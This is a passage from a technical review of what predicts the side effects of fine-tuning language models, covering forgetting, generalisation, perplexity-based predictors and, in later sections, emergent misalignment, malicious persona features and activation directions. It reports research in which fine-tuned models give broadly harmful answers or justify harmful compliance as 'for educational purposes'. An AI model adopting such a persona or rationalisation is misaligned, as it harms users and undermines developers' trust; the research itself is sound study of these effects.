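Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the base model, but removing it made little difference to forgetting in most cases. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers from the base model still caused severe forgetting, while generating new answers at the start of each pass over the data largely prevented it. Chen, Razin and colleagues therefore attribute the reduced forgetting to on-policy data, but they report that the relation between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments.

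*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) also tested whether larger KL divergence goes with more forgetting. It did on one dataset, but on another the correlation was often negative. Each correlation used only six points, so this is weak evidence that the relation found in the image experiment doesn't hold for every dataset.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses a simple mathematical model to explain why supervised fine-tuning can cause forgetting. It treats a language model's outputs as a mixture of old behaviour, with share β, and new behaviour, with share 1 − β. When the training data contain only new behaviour, the loss is lowest at β = 0, where the old behaviour is lost entirely. A real training run may stop well before that point.

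Another possible explanation is the learning rate. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) trained 1-billion-parameter Llama models to match the next-token probabilities of a larger model. They changed one factor at a time, including whether the small or the large model wrote the training answers. The learning rate affected average scores on older benchmarks much more than which model wrote the answers. At the lower learning rate, these scores changed by at most 1.3 points, while at five times that rate they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points.

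Piskorz and colleagues found that, with one of their two training objectives, a lower learning rate reduced forgetting with little loss of performance on the new task. Chen, Razin and colleagues had found that lowering the learning rate reduced both forgetting and learning in supervised fine-tuning. The results may differ because Piskorz and colleagues trained on a larger model's full probabilities, which carry more information than a single written answer.

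KL divergence can only be measured after fine-tuning, but a developer knows the learning rate and the source of the answers beforehand. Both can help rank recipes by expected forgetting, though neither gives the exact amount.

### Does reinforcement learning generalise better?

Keeping old abilities is different from doing well on shifted versions of a new task. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on tasks whose rules or visual appearance had changed. Models trained with reinforcement learning generalised to the new versions, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning mostly did not. The models still needed some supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning to stabilise the format of their answers.

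Later studies attribute much of this difference to the training data. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, found that supervised models failed on reworded instructions largely because every training example used the same template. Varying the prompts fixed this, and adding worked reasoning helped with harder problems. In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026), a student model trained with supervised fine-tuning did as well as the expert it copied on arithmetic problems with larger numbers if it could represent the expert's behaviour, but much worse if it could not.

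Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that the usual comparison gives reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning different amounts of data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. Reinforcement learning used eight generated answers per question, while supervised fine-tuning used only one correct answer. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on the other tasks from 33.8 to 43.8, and supervised fine-tuning did less well. With about 39,000 correct answers, supervised fine-tuning nearly matched reinforcement learning. Adding about 98,000 answers with wrong final results closed the remaining gap, and a mixture of answers from two models put supervised fine-tuning ahead.

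The best mixture took 90% of its answers from the model already trained by reinforcement learning, so a developer would have to do that training first. Some of the measured gap may also come from answer format. On the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, the reinforcement-learning model scored 45.7%, but a model fine-tuned on a stronger model's answers scored 1.1%. That is far below what guessing should achieve, which suggests that the model often failed to give its answer in the expected form.

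The length of training can also reverse the conclusion. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After one pass over the data, results outside mathematics improved little or worsened. After eight passes, accuracy rose from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming and from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions. The 8-billion-parameter version gained only 1.9 points on programming. A dataset of lower-quality solutions reduced the larger model's programming score to 20.4%. The same method therefore improved or worsened results depending on the base model, the data and the number of passes.

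On-policy data may still have an advantage under some distribution shifts. Piskorz and colleagues found that it helped on harder versions of an arithmetic game, although the advantage did not reliably persist after reinforcement learning. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), a model trained with an on-policy method answered out-of-distribution questions about newly taught facts almost perfectly, while one trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning did poorly.

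Neither method reliably prevents unwanted behaviour. The models that Ren and colleagues trained on long solutions became better at reasoning but more willing to answer harmful requests, often after writing a justification such as "for educational purposes". Cruz and colleagues found that reinforcement learning also tends to favour features that are easy to extract. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) report in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that reinforcement learning can produce emergent misalignment in reasoning models. A developer's plan to use reinforcement learning is therefore not enough to predict that a model will have no side effects.

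## Scores of the base model and of the candidate data

Besides the settings of the training run, a developer can predict generalisation from scores of the base model that take little compute to measure, such as how well it predicts text, how well it does a task from a few examples in its prompt, and how accurate probes on its activations are.

The most common of these scores is *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens it is

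PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pₜ)

where pₜ is the probability that the model gave to token t after seeing the tokens before it. If three tokens had probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4, the same as for a model that chooses among four equally likely tokens each time. The lowest possible value is 1.

Researchers use perplexity to compare base models on a fixed text, or to compare candidate datasets using a fixed base model.

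### Choosing between base models of the same size

Zeng, Hui and colleagues tested the first use in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025). They continued the pre-training of a 1-billion-parameter model in 50 ways, varying the training objective, the mix of text sources, the filtering and the learning rate. They fine-tuned all 50 variants on commonsense reasoning and on answering questions, both with retrieved documents and from memory. The task was to predict which variant in each of the 1,225 possible pairs would do better after fine-tuning.

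They compared five predictors. Two were measured on a public collection of text: ordinary perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts the next token, and gap-filling perplexity, which measures how well it restores short missing passages. The other three were few-shot accuracies on each kind of task, with one or five examples in the model's prompt. The table shows the share of pairs that each predictor got right, where chance is 50%.

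| Predictor | Commonsense | With documents | From memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33.2% | 38.0% | 35.4% |
| Gap-filling perplexity | 70.3% | 62.2% | 60.9% |
| Few-shot accuracy, commonsense | 57.3% | 56.9% | 52.5% |
| Few-shot accuracy, with documents | 69.6% | 76.6% | 70.4% |
| Few-shot accuracy, from memory | 43.7% | 44.7% | 46.7% |

Ordinary perplexity was wrong for more than 60% of pairs on every kind of task. For answering from memory, few-shot accuracy predicted fine-tuned accuracy on the same task slightly worse than chance. Few-shot accuracy with documents predicted fine-tuned accuracy on the other two kinds of task better than few-shot accuracy on those tasks did.

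Zeng and colleagues also trained a classifier to combine the five scores, using pairs of 30 variants, and tested it on pairs of the other 20. They repeated this with 20 random splits. On the held-out pairs for commonsense reasoning, the error rate was 69.4% for ordinary perplexity, 31.3% for few-shot accuracy with documents, and 24.7% for the classifier. On tasks with documents, the classifier's error rate was 27.3%, almost no improvement on the 27.6% of the best single score. On the third kind of task, it was 24.7%.

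The classifier also takes more compute than its inputs, because someone first has to fine-tune 30 variants to train it. Those variants don't have to be fine-tuned on the task of interest, since a classifier trained on one kind of task was still right for 71% to 73% of pairs on the others.

Accuracy was near chance for the fifth of pairs whose models differed least after fine-tuning and about 90% for the fifth whose models differed most. The random seed may have affected which model did better in some of the close pairs. When the researchers turned the classifier's predictions into a ranking, the top seven or eight models always included the best one. The classifier is therefore more useful for discarding weak candidates than for picking the best one.

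### Why perplexity misleads at a fixed size

Choosing the model with the lower perplexity was wrong for 69.4% of the held-out commonsense pairs, so choosing the one with the higher perplexity would have been right for about 69%, which is as good as the best single score. Four of the variants show where this reversed relationship comes from.

| Pre-training objective | Learning rate | Ordinary perplexity | Commonsense accuracy after fine-tuning |
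|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next token | 0.0001 | 2.53 | 70% |
| Predict the next token | 0.001 | 2.58 | 71% |
| Fill gaps | 0.0001 | 2.65 | 74% |
| Fill gaps | 0.001 | 3.27 | 75% |

Models trained to fill gaps in text had higher next-token perplexity, meaning they predicted the next token less well, but they performed better after fine-tuning. A higher learning rate also raised both perplexity and performance after fine-tuning. Next-token perplexity therefore mostly reflected how each model had been trained, and in this pool the training choices that raised it happened to help fine-tuning. The opposite could be true in a pool whose models differed in other ways, so choosing the model with the higher perplexity is not a safe rule.

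Across model sizes, perplexity and fine-tuned accuracy usually improve together, because a larger model trained with more computation usually predicts text better and also does better on most tasks. This common cause is missing among models of the same size, and their remaining differences can affect perplexity and accuracy in different ways.

More pre-training of the same kind can also make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, compared two versions of OLMo-1B after instruction tuning. The version pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion. They attribute this to the weights becoming more sensitive to any change as pre-training goes on. Scoring the unmodified model cannot reveal this sensitivity.

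### Choosing between datasets for one base model

The second use of perplexity has more support. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, trained more than 1,000 models from 12 base models of about 7 billion parameters, using ten datasets that covered instructions, code, mathematics and traditional language tasks. They tested the models on 12 benchmarks. Datasets with lower perplexity under the base model tended to produce larger gains. The correlation between gains and the similarity in meaning of dataset and benchmark was only 0.11 and not statistically significant.

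Most of these benchmarks differ from any one training set, so this is evidence about performance under shift, but it concerns broad gains rather than a particular failure like the one HANS tests. None of the base models had been instruction-tuned, so part of the gain may come from learning to answer in the expected format. With only ten datasets, perplexity could also be a proxy for another difference between them, such as the style of their answers.

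Zeng and colleagues found that lower perplexity usually predicted worse results after fine-tuning, while Harada and colleagues found that it predicted better ones. Both findings can be right, as a hypothetical example shows.

| Base model | General text | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.6 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| B | 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.5 |

To choose a base model, a developer compares perplexities down the "General text" column. Model A has the lower perplexity, but B could still do better after fine-tuning if A's advantage comes from its pre-training objective. To choose a dataset, the developer compares perplexities along a row. Because the model is the same across a row, the differences reflect how unfamiliar each dataset is to that model, which favours dataset 1 for A and dataset 2 for B. A developer who picked the lowest number in the last two columns, A with dataset 1, would be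 comparing base models by perplexity again.

Perplexity comparisons between models are also unreliable if they split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both give a sentence a probability of 1 in 4,096. The perplexity is 2 for a model that splits the sentence into 12 tokens and 4 for a model that splits it into six.

### Answers that fit the model

Harada and colleagues compared whole datasets with different questions, but other researchers compare different answers to the same questions. In *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (Ren, Wu and Liu, 2024), answers written by language models had lower perplexity than human answers, and models fine-tuned on them usually performed better. Mistral-7B solved 41.3% of the school problems in GSM8K before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on human solutions to algebra problems lowered this to 26.4%, while fine-tuning on GPT-4's solutions to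 the same problems raised it to 55.3%. GPT-4's solutions gave Llama 2 no such advantage, as it scored 35.0% after fine-tuning on them and 36.0% after fine-tuning on the human solutions.

Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, collected answers to each question from several models and kept the one to which the base model assigned the highest probability. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 41.5% on mathematics and coding benchmarks after fine-tuning on these answers. It averaged 38.8% when trained only on answers from the strongest model in the pool, which had 405 billion parameters, and 31.7% when trained on three times as many randomly chosen answers. The benchmarks covered the same subjects as the training data, so the distribution shift was mild.

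Selecting questions is a different problem, because a question with a high-perplexity answer may teach the model something new. Researchers have not agreed on whether to prefer low or high perplexity. The baselines in *InstructDiff* (2026) include selecting the examples with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity. *Data Whisperer* (2025) reports that the 1% of examples chosen by its method had below-average perplexity on three datasets, though it measured perplexity with GPT-4o mini instead of the model to be fine-tuned. Preferring lower perplexity must fail at the extreme, because a model has nothing to learn from text it already predicts with certainty.

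Even when the questions are fixed, choosing answers by perplexity can select the worse ones. Ren, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, give three cases comparing step-by-step answers with answers Claude wrote without special instructions.

| Base model and task | Answers | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Perplexity | Self-aligned perplexity |
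|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | Step by step | 62.7% | 2.09 | 2.26 |
| | Direct | 59.2% | 1.96 | 2.45 |
| Llama 3, MATH (competition problems) | Step by step | 56.0% | 1.88 | 1.91 |
| | Direct | 49.5% | 1.84 | 2.02 |
| Qwen2.5, use of tools | Step by step | 41.0% | 3.02 | 2.98 |
| | Direct | 46.1% | 3.14 | 2.90 |

Ordinary perplexity picks the worse set of answers in all three cases. The last column shows their alternative, which adds the base model's own answer to a different question to the prompt as an example of style. An answer then gets a low score only if it resembles what the model would write itself. This picks the better set each time, but they chose these cases to illustrate the method. Over all their tasks, selecting answers this way gave an average accuracy of 64.2%, compared with an average of 63.0% across the ways of generating answers and about 63.5% for the best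 single way. They tested each model on the dataset it was trained on, so the results do not cover distribution shift.

### Perplexity and forgetting

The perplexity of the training answers may also help predict side effects. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on programming or mathematics problems, using either the original answers, the model's rewordings of them, or answers that the model generated itself and that were filtered for correctness. The table shows changes from the scores before fine-tuning.

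| Training data | Perplexity | Change on the trained task | Average change on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, original answers | 4.83 | −2.2% | −34.7% |
| Programming, reworded | 1.69 | −9.6% | −5.3% |
| Programming, model's own | 1.16 | +1.6% | +3.1% |
| Mathematics, original answers | 2.45 | −17.8% | −14.1% |
| Mathematics, reworded | 2.11 | +4.8% | −1.1% |
| Mathematics, model's own | 1.34 | +9.6% | +0.3% |

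Within each subject, lower perplexity was associated with less forgetting. This relationship did not hold across subjects, since the reworded programming answers had lower perplexity than the reworded mathematics answers but caused more forgetting.

To test whether the unlikely tokens were responsible, Wu and colleagues kept the original answers but computed the loss only on tokens with a perplexity of 2.5 or less (a probability of at least 0.4). This excluded between a fifth and a quarter of the tokens. Average scores on other tasks then fell by only 0.2% after training on programming and 0.3% after training on mathematics, while scores on the trained tasks rose by 3.2% and 6.4% respectively.

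A likely reason is that unlikely tokens produce larger gradients. The gradient on the model's score for the correct token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so it is nine times larger when p is 0.1 than when p is 0.9. This is consistent with what Chen, Razin and colleagues found, that on-policy answers, which are probable under the model by construction, cause little forgetting. The evidence is about lost abilities and does not show that low-perplexity data prevents other side effects such as emergent misalignment.

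### Three probe accuracies

In *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022) used probes to forecast how well models would do after fine-tuning. Of the 25 models they studied, five were public models of BERT's generation, and the other 20 were copies of four of these that they had damaged by training on scrambled Wikipedia text.

For each model, they trained probes to detect seven properties of a sentence, such as its tense or whether its subject is plural, from each of 12 layers. This gave 84 accuracies per model. A linear regression then predicted the model's fine-tuned score on six standard language tasks. They measured success as the percentage by which the regression's typical error fell below that of a regression on random numbers:

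reduction = 100 × (RMSE_random − RMSE_probes) / RMSE_random

where RMSE is the square root of the mean squared error. With the best three probe accuracies for each task, the reduction ranged from 42% to 81%.

There are 95,284 ways to choose three accuracies out of 84. With only 25 models, some of these combinations will fit well by luck, even under cross-validation, and the best combination was different for every task. The damaged copies also make the problem easier, because a probe that detects the damage will predict a lower score. A developer choosing between undamaged models would have less information to predict from.

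The random-number baseline is also easy to beat when the regression has many inputs. Using all 12 layers of a single probe gave average reductions of 38% to 43%. But a regression on 12 random numbers, fitted to the 20 models in each training split, overfits, and its expected squared error is about three times that of always predicting the average score. Predicting the average would therefore achieve a reduction of roughly 42% without any probes. With three inputs, it would achieve only about 9%, so this overfitting does not explain the best results.

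Probe accuracy is also a less stable measure of extractability than description length, and Zhu and colleagues did not test whether description length would forecast better.

### What an in-distribution forecast leaves open

Zeng and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues, and Ren, Chen and Liu predicted only in-distribution scores, so their results do not show that the same predictors would work for HANS or any other shifted test. Whether a forecast for one kind of test can replace a forecast for the other depends on how different the candidates are, as older results on model size illustrate.

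Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, fine-tuned ten models on MNLI and tested them on HANS. Each score is an average over three runs.

| Model | Parameters | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4 million | 64.5% | 50.0% |
| BERT-mini | 11 million | 72.3% | 51.0% |
| BERT-small | 29 million | 76.5% | 50.4% |
| BERT-medium | 42 million | 79.6% | 51.0% |
| BERT-base | 110 million | 83.7% | 54.0% |
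| BERT-large | 340 million | 85.9% | 72.0% |
| ALBERT-base | 11 million | 83.1% | 66.6% |
| ALBERT-large | 17 million | 85.1% | 70.6% |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | 87.5% | 73.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 90.3% | 80.0% |

Within each family, the largest model did best on HANS. But the four smallest BERT models stayed at chance while their MNLI accuracy rose by 15 points, so extrapolating from them would not have predicted the improvement in larger models. The number of parameters also predicts HANS accuracy poorly across families. ALBERT-base, which reuses the same weights in every layer, has about a quarter as many parameters as BERT-medium but scored 16 points higher on HANS.

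The ten models came in almost the same order on HANS as on MNLI, with a Spearman correlation of 0.98. Because these models differ so much, a good forecast of in-distribution accuracy would also have predicted their order under shift, but it would not do so for similar candidates. When Bhargava and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base with their own training code, its MNLI accuracy stayed at 84% but its HANS accuracy rose from 54% to 69%. The 100 BERT models of McCoy and colleagues also had similar MNLI scores but very different HANS scores. Zeng and colleagues' variants are all the same size and share a starting model, so they are closer to these BERT models than to the first ten.

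Newer and much larger models can still do badly on HANS, as Boglioni and colleagues found.

### Type of task

A developer also knows before training whether the model will choose among fixed labels or write free text. In *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that this mattered when they fine-tuned Llama-2-7b on one dataset at a time and tested it on other datasets for the same task. The fine-tuned models beat the base model on paraphrase detection and natural language inference, and the best of them matched it on sentiment classification. When writing summaries and questions, they did worse than the base model given examples in its prompt, and more training data did not reliably help.

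Yang and colleagues suggest that classification transfers better because the set of possible answers stays the same, while good summaries of news articles and of scientific reviews look quite different. The scoring may also contribute. They scored classification by comparing only the probabilities of the allowed labels, so a model could not lose points by writing something else. They scored generated text by its overlap with a reference answer, which penalises any change of style or length.

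The pattern changed when the training prompts included worked examples, which improved results on shifted data for generation but not for classification. It also did not extend to new tasks. Fine-tuning on summarisation improved accuracy on MNLI, while fine-tuning on product reviews reduced it, even though both MNLI and the product review task are classification. Models trained on classification scored almost zero at writing summaries, mostly because they answered with a label. Changing the prompt format made the model trained on product reviews produce summaries again, so part of the apparent loss of ability was due to the prompt.

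## Distance between training data and test prompts inside the base model

Perplexity and few-shot accuracy give one score for a whole dataset or base model, so they cannot show which test prompts fine-tuning will affect most. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) ranks individual prompts by comparing the base model's activations on each prompt with its activations on the training data. The paper applies this method to emergent misalignment, which affects a model's answers to some unrelated prompts much more than others.

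### Measuring the distance

The method has five steps.

1. Run the base model on every prompt in the fine-tuning dataset. Record the activation at the last token of each prompt, at a layer near the middle of the network.
2. Average these activations to get the *centroid* of the training data, μ.
3. Run the base model on each test prompt and record its activation x at the same layer and position.
4. Compute the distance, 1 − (x·μ)/(‖x‖‖μ‖). The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.
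5. Fine-tune the model, let it answer the test prompts, and have another language model score the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 100. Then correlate distance with harmfulness.

The fifth step tests the forecast and is not needed to make it.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses two. Suppose two training prompts about medicine have activations (4, 2) and (4, 4). Their centroid is (4, 3).

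| Test prompt | Activation | Cosine similarity | Distance | Harmfulness after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can I stop my antibiotics early? | (8, 6) | 1.0 | 0.0 | 70 |
| How do I make money fast? | (5, 0) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 40 |
| Write a toast for my boss. | (0, 5) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 45 |
| How does a suspension bridge work? | (−3, 4) | 0.0 | 1.0 | 5 |

The Spearman correlation between distance and harmfulness is −0.8, so nearer prompts tend to get more harmful answers.

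Cosine similarity ignores the length of an activation. The antibiotics prompt would be only the third nearest by straight-line distance, because its activation is twice as long as the centroid. In a Gemma model fine-tuned on insecure code, the activations differed a great deal in length but little in angle, and using straight-line distance reversed the sign of the correlation.

### Results in twelve fine-tuned models

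Li and colleagues tested 12 combinations of base model and dataset. The six models had 14 to 32 billion parameters, and the four datasets contained insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. For test prompts, the researchers started with 2,000 from Chatbot Arena, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They kept the 822 that a small model had answered harmfully when instructed to be evil, so that every test prompt could draw a harmful answer.

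They sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into bins of at most 20 prompts, and correlated each bin's average distance with its average harmfulness. The correlation was negative in all 12 settings, with a mean of −0.73. For the same models before fine-tuning, it was −0.07, so the nearby prompts were not simply ones that the models already answered badly. In four models fine-tuned on insecure code, the correlation was also negative on the unfiltered 2,000 prompts, with a mean of −0.75.

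Averaging within bins makes the relation look much tighter than it is for single prompts. If the relation is linear and the remaining variation is independent from prompt to prompt, bins of m prompts turn an individual correlation r into roughly

r_bin = r / √(r² + (1 − r²)/m)

With m = 20, a correlation of only about −0.22 across individual prompts would produce the mean Pearson correlation of −0.72 that Li and colleagues report for the bins. Distance would then explain about 5% of the variance between individual prompts, so the method is better suited to finding risky groups of prompts than to predicting the answer to a particular prompt. The results for the untuned models show that binning does not create a relation where none exists, and some of the variation that binning removes is noise from judging one answer per prompt.

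The headline figures also come from the layer with the strongest correlation in each setting, but a developer would have to choose the layer without seeing the outcome. The correlation was negative across many layers, so the choice of layer probably affects how strong the correlation is more than whether there is one. The harmfulness scores are noisy too, as the judge's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.60 with human ratings of 200 responses.

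A more serious concern is that distance may partly measure how open-ended a prompt is. A model has less room to give a harmful answer to "Translate this sentence" than to "What should I do with my savings?" More open-ended prompts tended to lie much closer to the training data for the three advice datasets but not for insecure code, so open-endedness cannot explain the whole result.

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge how much room each prompt left for a coherent but misaligned answer. Prompts with more room had higher misalignment rates after fine-tuning. These judgements would be a useful baseline for activation distance, because they need neither the training data nor the base model's activations.

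### Why distance cannot identify a harmful dataset

When activations are taken at the last prompt token, the calculation doesn't include the training answers, so two datasets with the same questions have the same centroid even if one contains good advice and the other bad advice.

One such pair consists of good and bad answers to medical questions. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026), full fine-tuning of an instruction-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the bad answers produced misaligned responses 22% of the time, compared with 1% for the good answers. The distances would be the same in both cases.

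Distance also stays the same when the training method changes, even though the side effects can differ. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned the same model on insecure code and found that 3.4% of responses were misaligned after low-rank training but 0.3% after full fine-tuning. Distance can therefore help show a developer where to look for a harmful side effect, but the developer needs some other reason to expect one.

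### The effect of data format

The three advice datasets share a format as well as harmful content, and they usually cause more misalignment than insecure code does. To separate format from content, Li and colleagues rewrote training examples. In a dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences, one example paired the question "What kind of music do you like?" with an answer praising out-of-tune recorder solos. In the rewritten version, the user asks for a function that returns the assistant's favourite kind of music, and the function returns the same answer. They similarly rewrote bad medical advice as code, and insecure code as requests for advice.

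Changing the format alone reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. Li and colleagues conclude that advice-style data cause more misalignment because they are closer to the conversational questions in the test. A dataset's topic and the harmfulness of its answers are therefore not enough to predict its effect.

Some of this drop may come from the form of the models' answers. Wang and colleagues note that models fine-tuned on code tend to answer in code, which their evaluation does not count as misaligned. A model trained on medical advice written as functions could look safer for the same reason. Converting the advice into functions also changes the situation, since an error in a function that checks whether someone may donate blood is less direct than bad advice to a worried donor.

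Askin and colleagues found a related effect without using code. They built 12 datasets by crossing three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task as the training data than to prompts with the same topic. A model trained on bad medical tutoring would therefore be more likely to tutor badly in finance than to summarise medical texts badly.

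They saw the same pattern in a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, where they could vary topic similarity and task similarity separately. Misalignment in this model also spread further from tasks it had learned well. These results suggest that a test suite should vary the task as well as the topic.

### Rewording and the fitted direction

Distance predicts less well across different wordings of one question. Li and colleagues made 200 versions of each of eight standard test questions by adding one or a few random tokens at the end. These additions barely change the meaning, but the harmfulness of the answers varied widely, with an average spread across versions of a question of 52 to 74 points, depending on the model. Li and colleagues also tested 100 paraphrases.

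Distance discards information that may matter here. In the two-dimensional example, (5, 0) and (1.4, 4.8) are both at a distance of 0.2 from the centroid, but on opposite sides of it. Li and colleagues therefore fitted a direction v, using activations averaged over the base model's response instead of the last prompt token. The predicted harmfulness is (x − μ)·v, where v minimises

(1/n) Σ [(xᵢ − μ)·v − yᵢ]² + α‖v‖²

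Here yᵢ is the harmfulness of the fine-tuned model's answer to prompt i, n is the number of prompts, and α limits the size of v. They fitted v on the 822 Chatbot Arena prompts and tested it on the reworded questions. The table also includes a direction computed from the fine-tuned model's own activations. Better predictions give a more negative correlation for distance and a more positive one for the two directions.

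| Model and training data | Change to prompt | Distance | Misalignment direction | Fitted direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical | Added tokens | −0.06 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| | Paraphrase | −0.23 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Gemma-3-27B, insecure code | Added tokens | −0.10 | −0.06 | 0.55 |
| | Paraphrase | −0.03 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, insecure code | Added tokens | −0.12 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
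| | Paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

The fitted direction was the best predictor in every row, but fitting it requires scoring the fine-tuned model's answers to hundreds of prompts. A developer could use it to search for dangerous wordings after training. It cannot forecast the first run on a new dataset unless a direction fitted on one dataset also works for another, which these experiments did not test.

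The formula is also better for ranking prompts than for estimating how harmful an answer will be. It has no constant term, so a prompt exactly at the centroid gets a predicted harmfulness of zero, although the distance results suggest harmfulness should be high there.

### Prediction from activations and from loss

The regression by Zhang and colleagues, which explained 22% to 52% of the variance in alignment scores, has the same requirement. It predicted the scores from how strongly each test prompt's activation pointed along 150 random directions, and the researchers tested it on questions they had not used to fit it. The typical error fell from about 26 points to about 20 on everyday questions put to a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice.

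These figures are for individual questions, so they are not comparable with Li and colleagues' binned correlations. They are also averages over many answers per question, which removes some of the noise.

Activations from the purely pre-trained model predicted the scores about as well as those from the instruction-tuned model. Much of the relevant information about a prompt therefore exists before instruction tuning. But the same question can get different scores after training on different datasets.

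Zhang and colleagues also found that models that fit their training data more closely, as measured by lower training loss, were in most cases more misaligned. The link also held when they varied the learning schedule of a Qwen model trained on financial advice, where training loss correlated with alignment at 0.84 on the full set of 320 harmfulness questions. In some apparent exceptions, a run with lower loss scored higher on alignment than a run with higher loss. The gap was as large as 14 points out of 100 on a sample of 24 questions but at most 1.5 points on all 320, so these exceptions were mostly noise from the small sample.

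Comparisons between datasets can therefore be misleading if one model has learned its dataset more thoroughly than the other. For example, a dataset may look safe only because the model was trained with a lower learning rate and learned less from it.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a similar constraint in five models trained to give unsafe or flattering advice. They compared the rate of the unwanted behaviour on the training topic, p_in, with the rate on another topic, p_out. When training updated all layers, the rates approximately followed

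Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into the corresponding point on a normal distribution, and α and β are constants for each pair of topics. Changing the learning rate, weight decay or length of training mostly moved a model along the same line. Less spread to other topics came with weaker learning of the intended behaviour.

Changing which layers were trained did alter the line for unsafe advice. With medical training data and questions about home repairs, the slope β was 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained and 0.37 when only the last three were. It may therefore be due to the limits of learning schedules that Zhang and colleagues failed to find a better solution. The equation requires the fine-tuned model's in-domain rate, which is unavailable before training.

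### The case for a shared persona

Distance helps predict where misalignment appears, but it doesn't explain why narrow training changes answers to unrelated questions. One explanation is that a model learns to represent many kinds of character, or *personas*, during pre-training, and some of these are malicious. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice would strengthen a malicious persona, because doing so makes the advice more likely and reduces the training loss. The model would then also give bad answers to unrelated questions, because the persona isn't limited to medicine. This fits the finding by Soligo and colleagues that a broad solution is easier to learn than a narrow one.

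Wang and colleagues looked for such personas in GPT-4o with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks activations down into features, each with its own direction. One feature was strongly active on text by morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original model's activations made the model give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models' activations suppressed such answers. The change in this feature's activity perfectly separated the aligned models they examined from the misaligned ones.

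*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play in all four models studied, and weakened features for refusal and empathy. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, restoring some weakened features made misaligned models behave well again, so the change involves losing helpful traits as well as gaining harmful ones.

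*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that the relevant structure exists before fine-tuning. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct identical responses after two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. The differences in activations defined a small set of directions, or *subspace*, for each of four topics, including code. These subspaces overlapped by 0.51, compared with 0.0008 expected by chance. Nadaf then removed or added the shared part.

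| Intervention | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful fine-tuning | 27.7% |
| Shared subspace removed throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Random subspace removed throughout fine-tuning | 27.5% |
| Shared subspace added to the original model, strongest setting within the planned range | 45.4% |

The removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so less misalignment would be expected under any explanation. Removing the subspace from an already fine-tuned model reduced misalignment by only 36%, so the subspace may not account for all of the behaviour. All of these results come from one 14-billion-parameter model.

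### The case against a single direction

Li and colleagues challenged an earlier claim by Soligo and colleagues that models misaligned by different datasets have almost the same misalignment direction. They computed each direction from the difference between a model's activations on misaligned and aligned answers, then compared the directions across datasets.

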